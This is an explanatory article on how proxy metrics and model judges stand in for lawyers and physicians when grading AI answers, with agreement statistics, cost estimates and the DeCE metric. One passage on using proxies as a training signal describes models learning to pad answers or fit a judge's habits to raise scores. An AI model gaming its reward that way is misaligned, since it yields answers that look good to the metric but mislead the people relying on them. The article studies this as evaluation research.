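# Proxy metrics in place of expert graders for AI answers in law, medicine and other professions

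## Why expert grading is scarce and what is used in its place

Lawyers, doctors, and the people who would otherwise consult them now ask AI systems professional questions, and the firms that build or buy those systems need to know how good the answers are. Judging the answers properly takes a person qualified in the field. Qualified graders are few and expensive, and careful grading is slow, so most evaluators use a cheaper measure, or proxy, instead. Common proxies range from counting the words an answer shares with an expert's own answer to having a second AI system grade the answer. Most of the evidence on whether such proxies agree with experts comes from law and medicine.

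### What a grader has to check

A practising lawyer wrote the following question for Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on 413 questions of American law. A Virginia trucking company chose two refrigerated trailers and settled the specifications with the manufacturer. It then arranged for a finance company to buy the trailers for $85,000 each and lease them to it for 60 months, at $2,200 a month per trailer. Before signing the lease, the trucking company received a full copy of the purchase contract, including the manufacturer's two-year warranty. Four months after delivery, the compressors in both trailers failed. The manufacturer agreed to repair them but then went into liquidation, and the trustee refused to honour the warranty. The lease contains no warranty from the finance company and makes the rent "absolute and unconditional". The trucking company has stopped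 paying. Can it do that, and is the finance company responsible for the trailers?

One AI system answered no on both counts. It classed the lease as a "finance lease" under section 8.2A-103 of the Virginia Code, part of the state's version of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on commercial dealings. Under section 8.2A-407, a business that has accepted goods under such a lease must keep paying whatever happens to them. Sections 8.2A-212 and 8.2A-213 exempt finance leases from the usual implied warranties of quality and fitness. Section 8.2A-209 extends the manufacturer's warranty to the trucking company, which can enforce it only against the manufacturer, so the trucking company bears the loss from the liquidation.

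The answer reads well, but a grader can learn very little from that. A lawyer has to look up each section, confirm that it exists and compare the quoted words with the statute. Because the parties made their deal in early 2024, the lawyer also has to find out whether Virginia has amended any of these sections since then and which version applies. The lawyer must also decide whether the sections govern this lease at all. Section 8.2A-407 covers only finance leases that are not consumer leases, so the lawyer has to check the definition of a finance lease against the facts: who selected the trailers, why the finance company bought them and what the trucking company had received before it signed.

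After checking the authorities, the grader has to check the reasoning. The duty to keep paying begins with acceptance, and the system inferred acceptance from delivery and about four months of use. The question mentions the delivery and the date of the failures but no use. The inference is fair for freight trailers, but the grader still has to decide whether to allow it. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the page points to them. To notice whether an answer deals with revocation, the grader must already know that the Uniform Commercial Code lets a lessee revoke its acceptance in some circumstances, and that these are narrower for a finance lease.

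None of these checks can replace the others. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the test, describes how thirteen systems answered the trailer question. Five earned full marks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight sound authorities but missed one of the twelve required points, so a grader who looked only at citations would have passed its answer. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 would have passed a check of content alone, because it made all twelve points, but it cited no authorities. xAI's Grok 4.3 never searched the case-law database, cited three authorities and earned 76% of the available marks.

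### What the grading costs

*Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) estimates that grading one legal answer thoroughly takes around 45 minutes, including checking the citations, verifying the reasoning and considering whether the law applies to the facts. The paper, by a team at the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, proposed the DeCE metric.

Comparing ten systems on 500 questions produces 5,000 answers. At 45 minutes each, grading them would take 3,750 hours, or roughly two lawyers working full time for a year. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) valued the time of lawyers recruited through a data company at $125 an hour and that of lawyers at large firms at $1,000. At those rates, one opinion on each answer would cost between about $470,000 and $3.75 million. Three opinions per answer, the fewest that guarantee a majority on a pass-or-fail grade, would take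 11,250 hours. Each new version of a system would add 375 hours for a single opinion per answer.

Other experts have graded much faster. The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues took a median of 4.7 minutes to score an answer against a rubric, a list of criteria with points that an expert writes for one question. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians graded answers to patients' questions, taking about four minutes to rate an answer as a whole and nearly eight to rate six of its sentences one at a time.

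| What the expert does | Minutes per answer | Hours for 5,000 answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks citations, reasoning and applicability of a legal answer | 45 | 3,750 | Yu and colleagues |
| Rates six sentences of a medical answer | 7.7 | about 640 | Bologna and colleagues |
| Scores a legal answer against a ready rubric | 4.7 (median) | about 390 | Yang and colleagues |
| Rates a medical answer as a whole | 4.0 | about 330 | Bologna and colleagues |

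Most of the difference probably comes from the grading task itself. The medical answers were about a paragraph long, and Yang and colleagues encouraged their lawyers to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation. The memoranda that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for Drozdov and colleagues averaged 2,300 words, and nobody can look up every statute behind a memorandum of that length so quickly. Even quick grading can be expensive. Bologna and colleagues paid physicians from a freelance platform $25 an hour, so 330 hours would cost about $8,300. An oncologist can charge up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (2026), and at that rate the same hours would cost about $165,000.

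Researchers therefore use expert grades sparingly. Yu and colleagues had experts grade 100 answers in detail, from five systems on 20 questions, with one expert per answer. Yang and colleagues needed 51 lawyers and 242 hours, which they valued at about $48,500, to collect about 3,000 judgements on 30 tasks. They also let lawyers skip tasks outside their expertise. The pool of graders for any one question is smaller than the profession, since the trailer question, for example, calls for someone who knows commercial leasing.

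The usual solution is to have experts write material once and let a computer reuse it. Drozdov and colleagues spent about four attorney-hours on each question with its model answer, sources and rubric. *PLawBench* (2026), a test built on Chinese legal practice, took about three hours per question. At those rates, 500 questions take 1,500 to 2,000 hours to prepare before any answer is graded. Expert grading takes 375 hours for each system version, so the reusable material starts to save time at around the fourth to sixth version. Thomson Reuters (2026) says its own legal test set, CoCoBench, took more than 15,000 hours, including engineers' time.

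Once experts have prepared the grading material, further grading takes almost no additional effort. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics, which a language model used to produce over 216,000 scores across seven versions of a system that writes medical notes. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of OpenAI's medical test HealthBench, physicians spent about 80 hours on 80 cases, and the grading model made about 7,300 judgements an hour.

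### Target quality, proxies and what makes a measure good

Target quality is what the evaluator wants to know about an answer, such as whether it is correct, complete and safe to act on. It varies with the reader. Stanford Law School's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks*, a set of criteria for answers to the public's legal questions, includes plain language, concrete next steps and referrals to local services. A commercial lawyer would not miss these much in the trailer answer. A proxy is a cheaper measurement that an evaluator uses in place of a qualified expert's judgement of target quality. The Stanford list includes one criterion that it calls a proxy, the organisation behind the content, on the assumption that a group with legal training gives better answers. The list also separates coverage from accuracy. A person or machine with a little training can check whether an answer cites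 primary law, but checking whether it misstates that law takes much more training.

An expert grade is a judgement of an answer by someone qualified in the field, such as a lawyer or a physician. Evaluators usually measure proxies against expert grades, but experts disagree with each other, so an expert grade is not the same as target quality. A reference answer is an answer that an expert has written or approved, which evaluators compare other answers with.

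How useful a measurement is depends on its reliability and validity. Reliability is how far repeated measurements, or different graders, give the same result. Validity is how far a measurement tracks the quality it stands for. A measure can have one without the other. Word count, for example, is more consistent than any panel of lawyers could be, because recounting the words in the trailer answer always gives the same total. But the total would also stay the same if "No on both counts" were changed to "Yes on both counts", even though a client who followed the changed advice would default on the lease.

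Model judges, meaning language models that grade answers, can also agree with one another without agreeing closely with human graders. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had three model judges and three senior law students rate how thoroughly an AI system reasoned through cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the judges reached 0.41 among themselves and the students only 0.09. Yet each judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average, from 0.16 to 0.33. It is unclear how badly this reflects on the judges, because the students were not yet qualified lawyers and gave nearly everything a high mark, which leaves little variation for any judge to track. A medical study, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), measured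 four model judges against clinicians on 50 answers. All four were more lenient than the stricter clinician, and adding judges from more companies made the panel more reliable without bringing it closer to the clinicians.

### Five kinds of proxy

The common proxies need different amounts of expert work, and are listed here from most to least. For rubrics scored by a model, an expert sets out what a good answer to each question should contain or avoid, and a language model checks each criterion. Text similarity measures how closely an answer matches a reference answer in wording or meaning. Citation overlap is the share of authorities that the two answers have in common, so it needs only the authorities from the reference answer. Citation support measures whether each cited source backs the statement attached to it, which requires no expert material for the individual question. An overall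 verdict by a model can require no expert work at all, since the evaluator can simply give a language model the question and the answer and ask for a mark, although many evaluators add a reference answer or a rubric to make the marks more consistent.

### Three uses that need different degrees of trust

Whether a metric is valid depends on what it is used for. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, points out that a metric's grades can correlate perfectly with those of human graders and still all be three points too high. This error does not affect a ranking, but it can determine whether an answer passes or fails.

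Ranking systems is the least demanding use of a proxy. A proxy that is too harsh or too lenient by the same amount for every system still puts them in the right order, and errors on single answers tend to cancel out over hundreds of questions. Even word count is somewhat useful here. Drozdov and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.7 between the average length of a system's answers and its share of fully correct ones, presumably because more capable systems also wrote more. But an error that favours some systems over others can put them in the wrong order, especially when scores are close. In the standings that Vals AI published on 5 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.77% and three systems followed at 55.29%, a difference of one question on a test set of 208.

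Deciding whether a system is good enough to deploy requires accurate scores as well as an accurate ranking. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had a model judge and a human team, made up of a legal expert and two students, score the same answers from fifteen systems. The study's comparisons between systems held up, but the judge rated 8.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, while the human team rated 41.8% useful. A firm requiring, say, 30% useful answers would have accepted this performance on the human team's figures but rejected it on the judge's. No standard correction will fix this, because the Colombian judge was too strict and the medical judges were too lenient.

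Providing a training signal is the most demanding use of a proxy. Developers can reward a model during training for answers that score well on the proxy, or rewrite its instructions until the scores rise. Unlike ranking, both methods push the model towards answers that the proxy overrates, because these raise the score as well as good answers do. A system rewarded for word count will learn to pad its answers, however well length correlated with quality beforehand. Nagl describes a milder case from earlier experiments with Swiss law exam questions, in which instructions optimised against a strict model judge came to fit that judge's habits, while those optimised against a lenient judge carried over better to other judges.

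## Testing a proxy against experts who disagree with one another

A comparison between a proxy's grades and experts' grades is hard to interpret. Experts disagree with one another, so the proxy has no fixed set of right grades to match, and two statistics can give opposite impressions of the same grades. Studies also report different statistics. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used model judges on medical tasks, and the measures it recorded include percentage agreement, Cohen's kappa, F1 and several kinds of correlation.

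### Agreement statistics

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the proxy and the experts give the same verdict. If experts accept 90 of 100 answers and a model judge accepts all 100, raw agreement is 90%, even though the judge accepted all 10 answers the experts rejected.

Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

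Chance agreement is how often the two graders would agree if each kept its acceptance rate but chose which answers to accept at random. In the example, both would accept 0.9 × 1.0 = 90% of answers and both would reject 0.1 × 0 = 0%, so chance agreement is 90%. Observed agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0.

Macro-F1 is instead the plain average of the F1 scores for each verdict, so the ten rejections count as much as the ninety acceptances. The F1 for rejections, for example, combines the share of the judge's rejections that the experts agreed with and the share of the experts' rejections that the judge matched. The judge that accepts everything has an F1 of 0.95 for acceptances and 0 for rejections, so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

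A second judge might also reject ten answers, including five that the experts rejected. It has the same raw agreement as the first judge but is clearly more useful.

| Statistic | Judge that accepts all 100 | Judge that finds 5 of the 10 bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.44 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The last row shows that a kappa of 0.80 can be excellent or worthless, depending on which version of kappa a study used. Randolph's version sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible grades, regardless of how often the graders gave each grade. For pass-or-fail verdicts that is 50%, so the judge that accepts everything scores 0.80.

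Evaluators mostly use correlations to compare marks on a scale. Pearson's measures how closely two sets of marks follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of answer pairs that two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Four answers make six pairs, so a judge that reverses one pair has a tau of (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

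Unlike these correlations, weighted kappa falls when one judge marks everyone higher than another judge does by the same amount, because it counts a disagreement more heavily the further apart the two marks are. In *GPBAM* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), three model judges scored essays that 32 AI systems wrote on 81 German public-law exam cases. Two of the judges ranked the systems almost identically (Spearman correlation 0.99). But one gave an average of 33.4 points out of 100 and the other 24.8, and their weighted kappa was lower, at 0.82.

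### Single answers and whole systems

A proxy can agree with experts on single answers (answer-level agreement) but not on which AI system is better on average (system-level agreement), or the reverse. The following invented example shows this with 100 answers from each of three systems.

| System | Experts pass | Proxy passes | Same verdict | Same verdict expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
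| A | 80 | 70 | 62 | 62 |
| B | 60 | 55 | 51 | 51 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 52 | 52 |

The proxy ranks the systems correctly, so Kendall's tau is 1. Within each system, however, it agrees with the experts no more often than chance. Across all 300 answers, it agrees with them 55% of the time, and Cohen's kappa is 0.08. This happens when a proxy measures something that differs between systems, such as answer length, but has little to do with which of a system's answers are good. It could help a firm choose between systems A and C, but not help a lawyer decide which of A's answers to check again.

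System-level figures also rest on few observations. The table covers 300 answers but only three systems, and a proxy that ranked the systems at random would get the order right one time in six.

The same gap is smaller in the essays that Al Zubaer and colleagues collected. Each pair of model judges had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 to 0.99 across the 32 systems, but only 0.78 to 0.81 across single essays, because averaging 81 essays per system cancels much of the variation. No lawyer graded the essays, so these figures measure only agreement between the model judges.

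### How much experts disagree

The largest body of evidence on medical graders comes from HealthBench, for which 186 physicians gave 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts on whether an AI answer met a particular criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed these verdicts, which covered 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs. They said yes 77% of the time, and two graders who said yes at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of pairs, so kappa is a little under 0.4.

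The study then divided the variance in the verdicts into three parts. Differences between physicians, some of whom say yes more readily than others, made up 2.4%. Differences between criteria, some of which are easier to meet, made up 15.8%. The residual, which neither the physician nor the criterion explained, made up the other 81.8%.

Borgohain and Mariathas treat the residual as noise, which they attribute to physicians reacting differently to particular cases or the same physician judging differently on different days. This probably overstates the noise, because their statistical model has no term for the individual case. The residual therefore also includes real differences between answers, where physicians agree that one answer meets the criterion and another does not. A rough estimate from the rate of splits is that about 60 of the 82 percentage points are disagreement and the other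 20 or so are differences that physicians agree on.

Even so, the disagreement is large and mostly unexplained. Removing the votes of seven unusually inconsistent or extreme physicians lowered the rate of splits by only 0.06 percentage points. A model using features such as answer length predicted splits only slightly better than chance. Splits were most clearly linked to missing information. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain. But this distinction explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the rest comes from individual physicians grading inconsistently.

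In a smaller study, *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("Every marking a different grade", 2024), Hufeld had 23 people mark student answers to a practice exam in administrative law at the University of Munich. Each of the 15 scripts received 15 or 16 marks on a scale from 0 to 18, with 4 needed to pass. The highest and lowest marks for a script differed by 6.47 points on average, and one script received marks from 4 to 14. Four scripts had average marks below the pass mark, but 44% of the individual marks they received were passes.

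The gap of 6.47 is between the extremes of a large group, and most evaluations have only two or three graders. The marks on a script had an average standard deviation of 1.85, so two markers picked at random would typically differ by about two points. Most of the markers were doctoral students or law graduates with good results, and some may never have marked before. Hufeld gave them a model solution but no instructions on how to mark. Stricter procedures may help. Bologna and colleagues found that they do for some qualities. In a later German article, *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata* (2025), Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues, including Hufeld, concluded that marking with a fixed points scheme is more objective.

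Individual leniency seems to matter more in Hufeld's data than in HealthBench. Two markers who read the same ten scripts gave averages of 8.4 and 4.7. This may be because a 19-step scale lets each marker decide what an ordinary script is worth, while a yes-or-no criterion leaves less room for that.

Bologna and colleagues directly tested how the grading task affects agreement. The study used 300 answers from physicians, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three physicians graded each answer as a whole (coarse) and sentence by sentence (fine-grained). The figures below are Randolph's kappa. Cohen's kappa would probably be lower because many of the grades were favourable.

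| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

The ranges for sentences depend on how the study combined the grades. Physicians can often check whether one sentence is correct without reading the rest, which may be why grading by sentence improved agreement on correctness, but relevance depends on the whole answer. To judge whether an answer communicates the risks, a physician has to think of the warnings it should have contained, and neither method produced good agreement on that. Fine-grained grading need not take more time, because grading three sentences per answer gave much the same ratings as grading six, in about half the time.

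The grading method also changed which answers scored highest. When physicians graded whole answers, those written by other physicians came last for correctness, at 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. When they graded individual sentences, the physicians' answers came first, at 0.99. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the whole-answer grades gave the AI answers credit for being longer and more elaborate. If so, a proxy tested against those grades would have had to favor such answers to score well.

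### The ceiling and the choice of standard

When two physicians disagree on a case, a judge can match only one of them. In HealthBench, 94% of cases have exactly two graders, and the graders split on 22.5% of cases. Even a judge that was right on every agreed case would miss half of the verdicts in the split cases, which limits its raw agreement with individual verdicts to about 89%. That ceiling is well above the 77.5% rate at which the physicians agree with each other.

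HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians, whose macro-F1 against each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that the grader's score mostly reflects disagreement among physicians and should not count as a limitation of the model. They may be right, but the overall score cannot establish this, because a grader could get the same score by making mistakes on cases where the physicians agree. They also suggest reporting results separately for cases where physicians agree and cases where they disagree, which would help settle the question.

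When experts disagree, the evaluator also has to choose whether to compare the proxy with the majority, the average, the strictest expert or whichever expert is closest to the proxy. This choice can change the result greatly. Suppose three experts each pass or fail the same 100 answers. The proxy could agree with at least one expert on 83 answers but with the majority on only 51. It would have sided with a lone dissenter on 32 answers and contradicted all three experts on the other 17.

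An evaluator could truthfully report a proxy's agreement with the experts as 0.83, counting a match with any expert, or as 0.51, counting only matches with the majority. Tossing a coin could produce the higher figure. If the experts split on 66 of 100 answers, any verdict on those 66 matches at least one expert, and a coin would match the experts on half of the other 34, for a total of 83. Against the majority, the coin would score 50.

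It is sometimes reasonable to count a proxy as correct when it agrees with at least one expert, because a legal question can have more than one defensible answer. But the evaluator should also report how often an expert left out of the panel, or a coin flip, would meet the same standard. For medical safety, it may be better to compare the proxy with the strictest expert, since one physician may have noticed a danger that the others missed.

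### The alternative annotator test

None of these statistics comes with an agreed pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore proposed a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer. It asks whether a model judge represents a group of experts about as well as one of its own members does. The steps are:

1. At least three experts and the judge grade the same random sample of answers. Calderon and colleagues found that 50 to 100 answers are usually enough.
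2. The evaluator sets one expert aside. For each answer, the evaluator measures how well the judge matches the remaining experts and how well the expert who was set aside matches them.
3. The evaluator counts the share of answers on which the judge did at least as well as that expert, and the share on which the expert did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. A statistical test, normally a paired t-test, checks whether the judge's share is above the expert's share minus a margin. The margin gives the judge credit for being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for casual online workers.
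5. The evaluator repeats this for every expert and corrects for having run several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the experts, which means two out of three.

In the example from the start of the section, the result depends on the margin. Three experts accept the same 90 answers and reject the same 10, and the judge accepts all 100. Whichever expert the evaluator sets aside, the judge ties on 90 answers and loses on 10, so its share is 0.90 and the expert's is 1.00. With a margin of 0.2, the judge's share must be significantly above 0.80, and on 100 answers it is (t is about 3.3). The judge therefore wins against all three experts and passes, even though it found none of the bad answers. With a margin of 0.1, it fails because its share would have to be significantly above 0.90.

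On a set of machine-written summaries, human experts gave the top mark for consistency 89% of the time. Of the six models that Calderon and colleagues tried without examples in the prompt, only Mistral 7B, a small model, passed their test for consistency. It was also the only one to give top marks about as often as the experts. Across all four qualities, its marks had a correlation of just 0.12 with theirs. Calderon and colleagues present this as a strength of their test because it detects a match that correlation misses. They also offer a version that gives rarer grades more weight, which evaluators in law and medicine should probably use whenever most answers are acceptable.

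Another drawback in these fields is that the margin is largest for experts, because their time costs most. The judge therefore gets the most leeway where mistakes may do the most harm. Calderon and colleagues accept any margin that the evaluator can justify, and mention the consequences of mistakes as one consideration. In their experiments, nearly every model passed in nearly every case with margins above 0.3, and nearly every model failed with margins below 0.05.

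A newer version changes both the margin and the sampling. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly draws a few human grades for each answer, replaces one with the judge's grade, and checks whether agreement in the group falls. By default, disagreement may rise by no more than 10%. The judge that accepts everything fails this version because the experts in the example agree perfectly, so no increase in disagreement is allowed. The same experts no longer have to grade every answer, but each answer still needs three grades, which rules out most of HealthBench. With standard prompts, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. Omar and colleagues warn that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a minority of graders. If one specialist on a panel sees a problem that the generalists overlook, a judge that also overlooks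 it can still pass.

### Can a judge replace experts if it agrees with them as well as they agree with each other?

Many evaluators treat the level of agreement between experts as the natural standard for a judge. It is a reasonable first check, since there is little reason to use a judge that falls far short of it. Bologna and colleagues found that GPT-4o met this standard for correctness and relevance, but they recommend the model only as a supplement to physicians.

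When agreement is measured as a raw percentage, a proxy can nearly meet the standard without assessing the answers at all. The physicians in HealthBench said yes in 77.0% of their verdicts and agreed with each other on 77.5% of cases, so a judge that always said yes would agree with them nearly as often as they agree with each other. Cohen's kappa or macro-F1 would give this judge a low score, but the standard has other weaknesses that a better statistic does not fix.

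One concern is that the standard is lowest where experts agree least. Agreement among Bologna and colleagues' physicians was only 0.24 on whether a whole answer communicated the risks, so a judge could match them there with very poor grading. Calderon and colleagues raise the same concern about their own test, which a judge can pass if it is compared with weak graders, and they ask evaluators always to report how well the human graders agreed.

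Shared errors are harder to detect. A grader, whether a physician or a model, who agreed with HealthBench's physicians as often as they agree with each other would contradict them on about one in seven of the cases where two physicians gave the same verdict. But different physicians are likely to make at least some of their mistakes on different answers, so a panel can outvote whoever is wrong, while a single model judge may make the same mistake every time a certain kind of answer comes up. Adding more judges helps only if they have different weaknesses. The three original judges used by Al Zubaer and colleagues agreed closely with each other. When the researchers had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, regrade 21 of the essays, it ordered them much as the three had but was harsher on the essays they had rated highly. Its comments suggest that they had been too forgiving of invented legal provisions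 and reversed conclusions.

Experts and judges can also share errors. If both prefer longer answers, they agree more often and the proxy looks more valid, although neither is measuring correctness. The physicians' change of mind about their colleagues' shorter answers suggests that this could happen.

A model judge can also be too lenient while staying within the normal range of human disagreement. In Hufeld's study, two markers read the same ten scripts. The more generous passed all ten and the stricter failed five, so a model as generous as the first would look like an ordinary marker. In a real exam, students may get either marker, and generous and strict marking partly balance out over many students. If a firm used the generous judge for every answer, there would be no strict marking to offset it, and the pass rate would be too high. To detect this, an evaluator needs to compare average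 marks and pass rates as well as agreement.

Rare, dangerous mistakes barely affect any overall figure. Suppose one answer in 100 recommends a harmful dose and the judge misses every one. Its raw agreement with experts falls by only one percentage point. A random sample of 100 answers, the size treated as sufficient in both replacement tests, has a 37% chance of containing no such answer. To find 30 such answers, experts would have to grade about 3,000, which would take 200 hours even at four minutes each. A faster method is to plant known errors in otherwise good answers and count how many the judge catches, although planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones AI systems make.

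## Comparing an answer with an expert's reference answer

Once an expert has written a good answer to a question, a computer can grade other answers by how closely they resemble it. The method comes from machine translation, where committees of human raters were too slow and expensive to consult after every change to a system. In *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) assumed that the closer a machine translation is to a professional's, the better it is. They tested a metric called BLEU on translations from Chinese by three systems and two people. Across these five translators, its scores had a correlation of 0.99 with those of English-speaking raters, but this figure doesn't show how well BLEU grades single sentences. Evaluators in law and medicine also adopted the metric, although two good answers to a legal question usually have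 fewer words in common than two good translations of a sentence.

### Counting shared words

BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, it computes precision, the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts only as often as the reference contains it, so an answer gains nothing by repeating a phrase. The score combines the four precisions:

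BLEU = brevity penalty × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty is 1 unless the answer is shorter than the reference, in which case it falls below 1.

*ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of metrics, also called ROUGE, for grading summaries. They mainly measure recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the answer. ROUGE-1 uses single words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. Many studies combine ROUGE's recall with precision in an F1 score.

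Suppose the expert's 11-word reference answer to the trailer question is "The trucking company is liable for rent after the trailers fail". Two 12-word answers score as follows.

| Answer | Words shared | Precision | Recall | F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The trucking company is not liable for rent after the trailers fail." | 11 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| "The lessee still owes rent even though the trailers have broken down." | 4 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0 |

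The wrong answer contains every word of the reference, and its extra "not" barely lowers the score. The correct answer shares only "rent", "trailers" and two uses of "the" with the reference, and its BLEU score is 0 because no three consecutive words match.

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) proposed a metric that recognises paraphrases. A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers (a vector) that depends on the words around it. Words with similar meanings in context get similar vectors. Recall is the average similarity between each word of the reference and the most similar word in the answer. Precision is the same calculation starting from the answer's words, and the final score is usually the F1 of the two. "Owes" can therefore get credit for matching "liable", but the wrong answer still has an almost perfect match for every word except "not".

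In *LexFlip*, Baral (2026) measured how much such small changes matter by making 373 edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes, for example replacing "must" with "may", deleting a negation or multiplying an amount by ten. The edited sentences averaged 0.98 on BERTScore, where an identical sentence scores 1 and an unrelated one 0.19. An entailment model, which predicts whether one sentence follows from another, gave them 0.27, compared with 0.78 for identical sentences and 0.01 for unrelated ones. This result may overstate how well the model handles law, since entailment models are trained on many contrasts of this kind, and Baral did not check how they score harmless rewording.

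A metric can miss these reversals and still correlate with human ratings. Baral also used 297 insurance clauses that a language model had simplified and five law students had rated for how well they kept the legal meaning. The best similarity metric correlated with the ratings at 0.48. The difference in length between the original and simplified clauses correlated at 0.64, probably because the most common error was leaving something out.

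An evaluator also cannot read a raw BERTScore as a grade. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) found that BERTScore rated the preservation of legal meaning higher than human raters did in 82% of cases. This is partly because even unrelated sentences get fairly high scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling the metric so that random pairs of sentences score about 0, which makes the numbers easier to read but leaves every ranking unchanged. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* still reports BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, but only as supporting measures of resemblance to the reference.

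### From words to claims

A language model can compare the claims in an answer with those in the expert's reference answer. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference's required points that the answer makes.

DeCE, the metric that Yu and colleagues proposed, works this way. It needs a reference in two parts. The required part contains what any good answer must say, such as the rule that governs the question, and the helpful part contains supporting material, such as cases that apply the rule. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the published test, then does the following:

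1. It turns the required part of the reference into a list of criteria.
2. It decides whether the answer satisfies each criterion.
3. It splits the answer into elements, such as legal principles, conditions and cited authorities.
4. It decides whether the reference, including the helpful part, supports each element.

The scores are:

recall = criteria satisfied / all criteria

precision = elements supported / all elements

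F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

F2 gives recall more weight than precision. An answer that satisfies every criterion but has support for only 40% of its elements gets an F2 of 0.77, while one that has support for every element but satisfies only 40% of the criteria gets 0.45.

In the trailer example, the wrong answer should score 0 on both precision and recall, and the paraphrase should score 1 on both. This depends on the language model detecting the "not". When Baral asked a language model to mark edited statutes out of ten, deducting a point per legal error, sentences with their legal effect reversed still averaged 6.7, largely because the marking scheme treated a reversal as a single error. A simpler instruction made the same model much stricter. DeCE's yes-or-no decisions avoid this problem, but a reversed point still lowers the score no more than any other missing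 point.

Legal experts checked all 979 criteria that the model wrote for Yu and colleagues' 224 questions. They accepted 87% as written, changed 12%, rejected seven and added 20. Some changes made the criteria less rigid. For example, one criterion required an answer to cite either of two named cases, and the experts changed it to also allow any other relevant case that established the same principles of municipal liability.

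### How closely DeCE matched lawyers

Five AI systems used the same retrieved documents to answer the 224 questions on US state and federal law. Four American legal experts, each with at least ten years in practice or academia, gave GPT-4o's answers to all 224 questions an overall mark from 0 to 4. They also graded the precision and recall of all five systems' answers to 20 randomly chosen questions. The main result comes from these 100 answers. The table gives Pearson correlations with both kinds of expert grade.

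| Metric | Experts' F2, 100 answers from five systems | Experts' overall mark, GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Single mark from a language model | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| DeCE (F2) | 0.78 | 0.46 |

In the first column, DeCE has by far the highest correlation, and the correlations for ROUGE-L and BLEU are too weak to distinguish from zero. In the second, the single mark from a language model has a higher correlation than DeCE. Each method agreed best with expert grades that had the same structure as its own. DeCE's correlation of 0.78 is therefore good evidence that it can reproduce an expert's point-by-point check, but weaker evidence that it can reproduce the expert's opinion of the whole answer.

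Shared structure does not fully explain DeCE's advantage. Yu and colleagues also used two older methods, GPTScore and G-Eval, to produce precision and recall scores with the same language model and references. The resulting F2 scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.48 and 0.42. GPTScore matched DeCE on precision, with a correlation of 0.69, but on recall its correlation was 0.56 and DeCE's was 0.80. DeCE's advantage therefore probably came from having separate criteria for each question. The experts also graded recall by checking criteria, and if they used the same list as DeCE, that would account for some of the advantage.

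Yu and colleagues' choice of F2 as the headline measure also helped DeCE. They chose it partly because they had already seen that DeCE's recall agreed with the experts better than its precision did.

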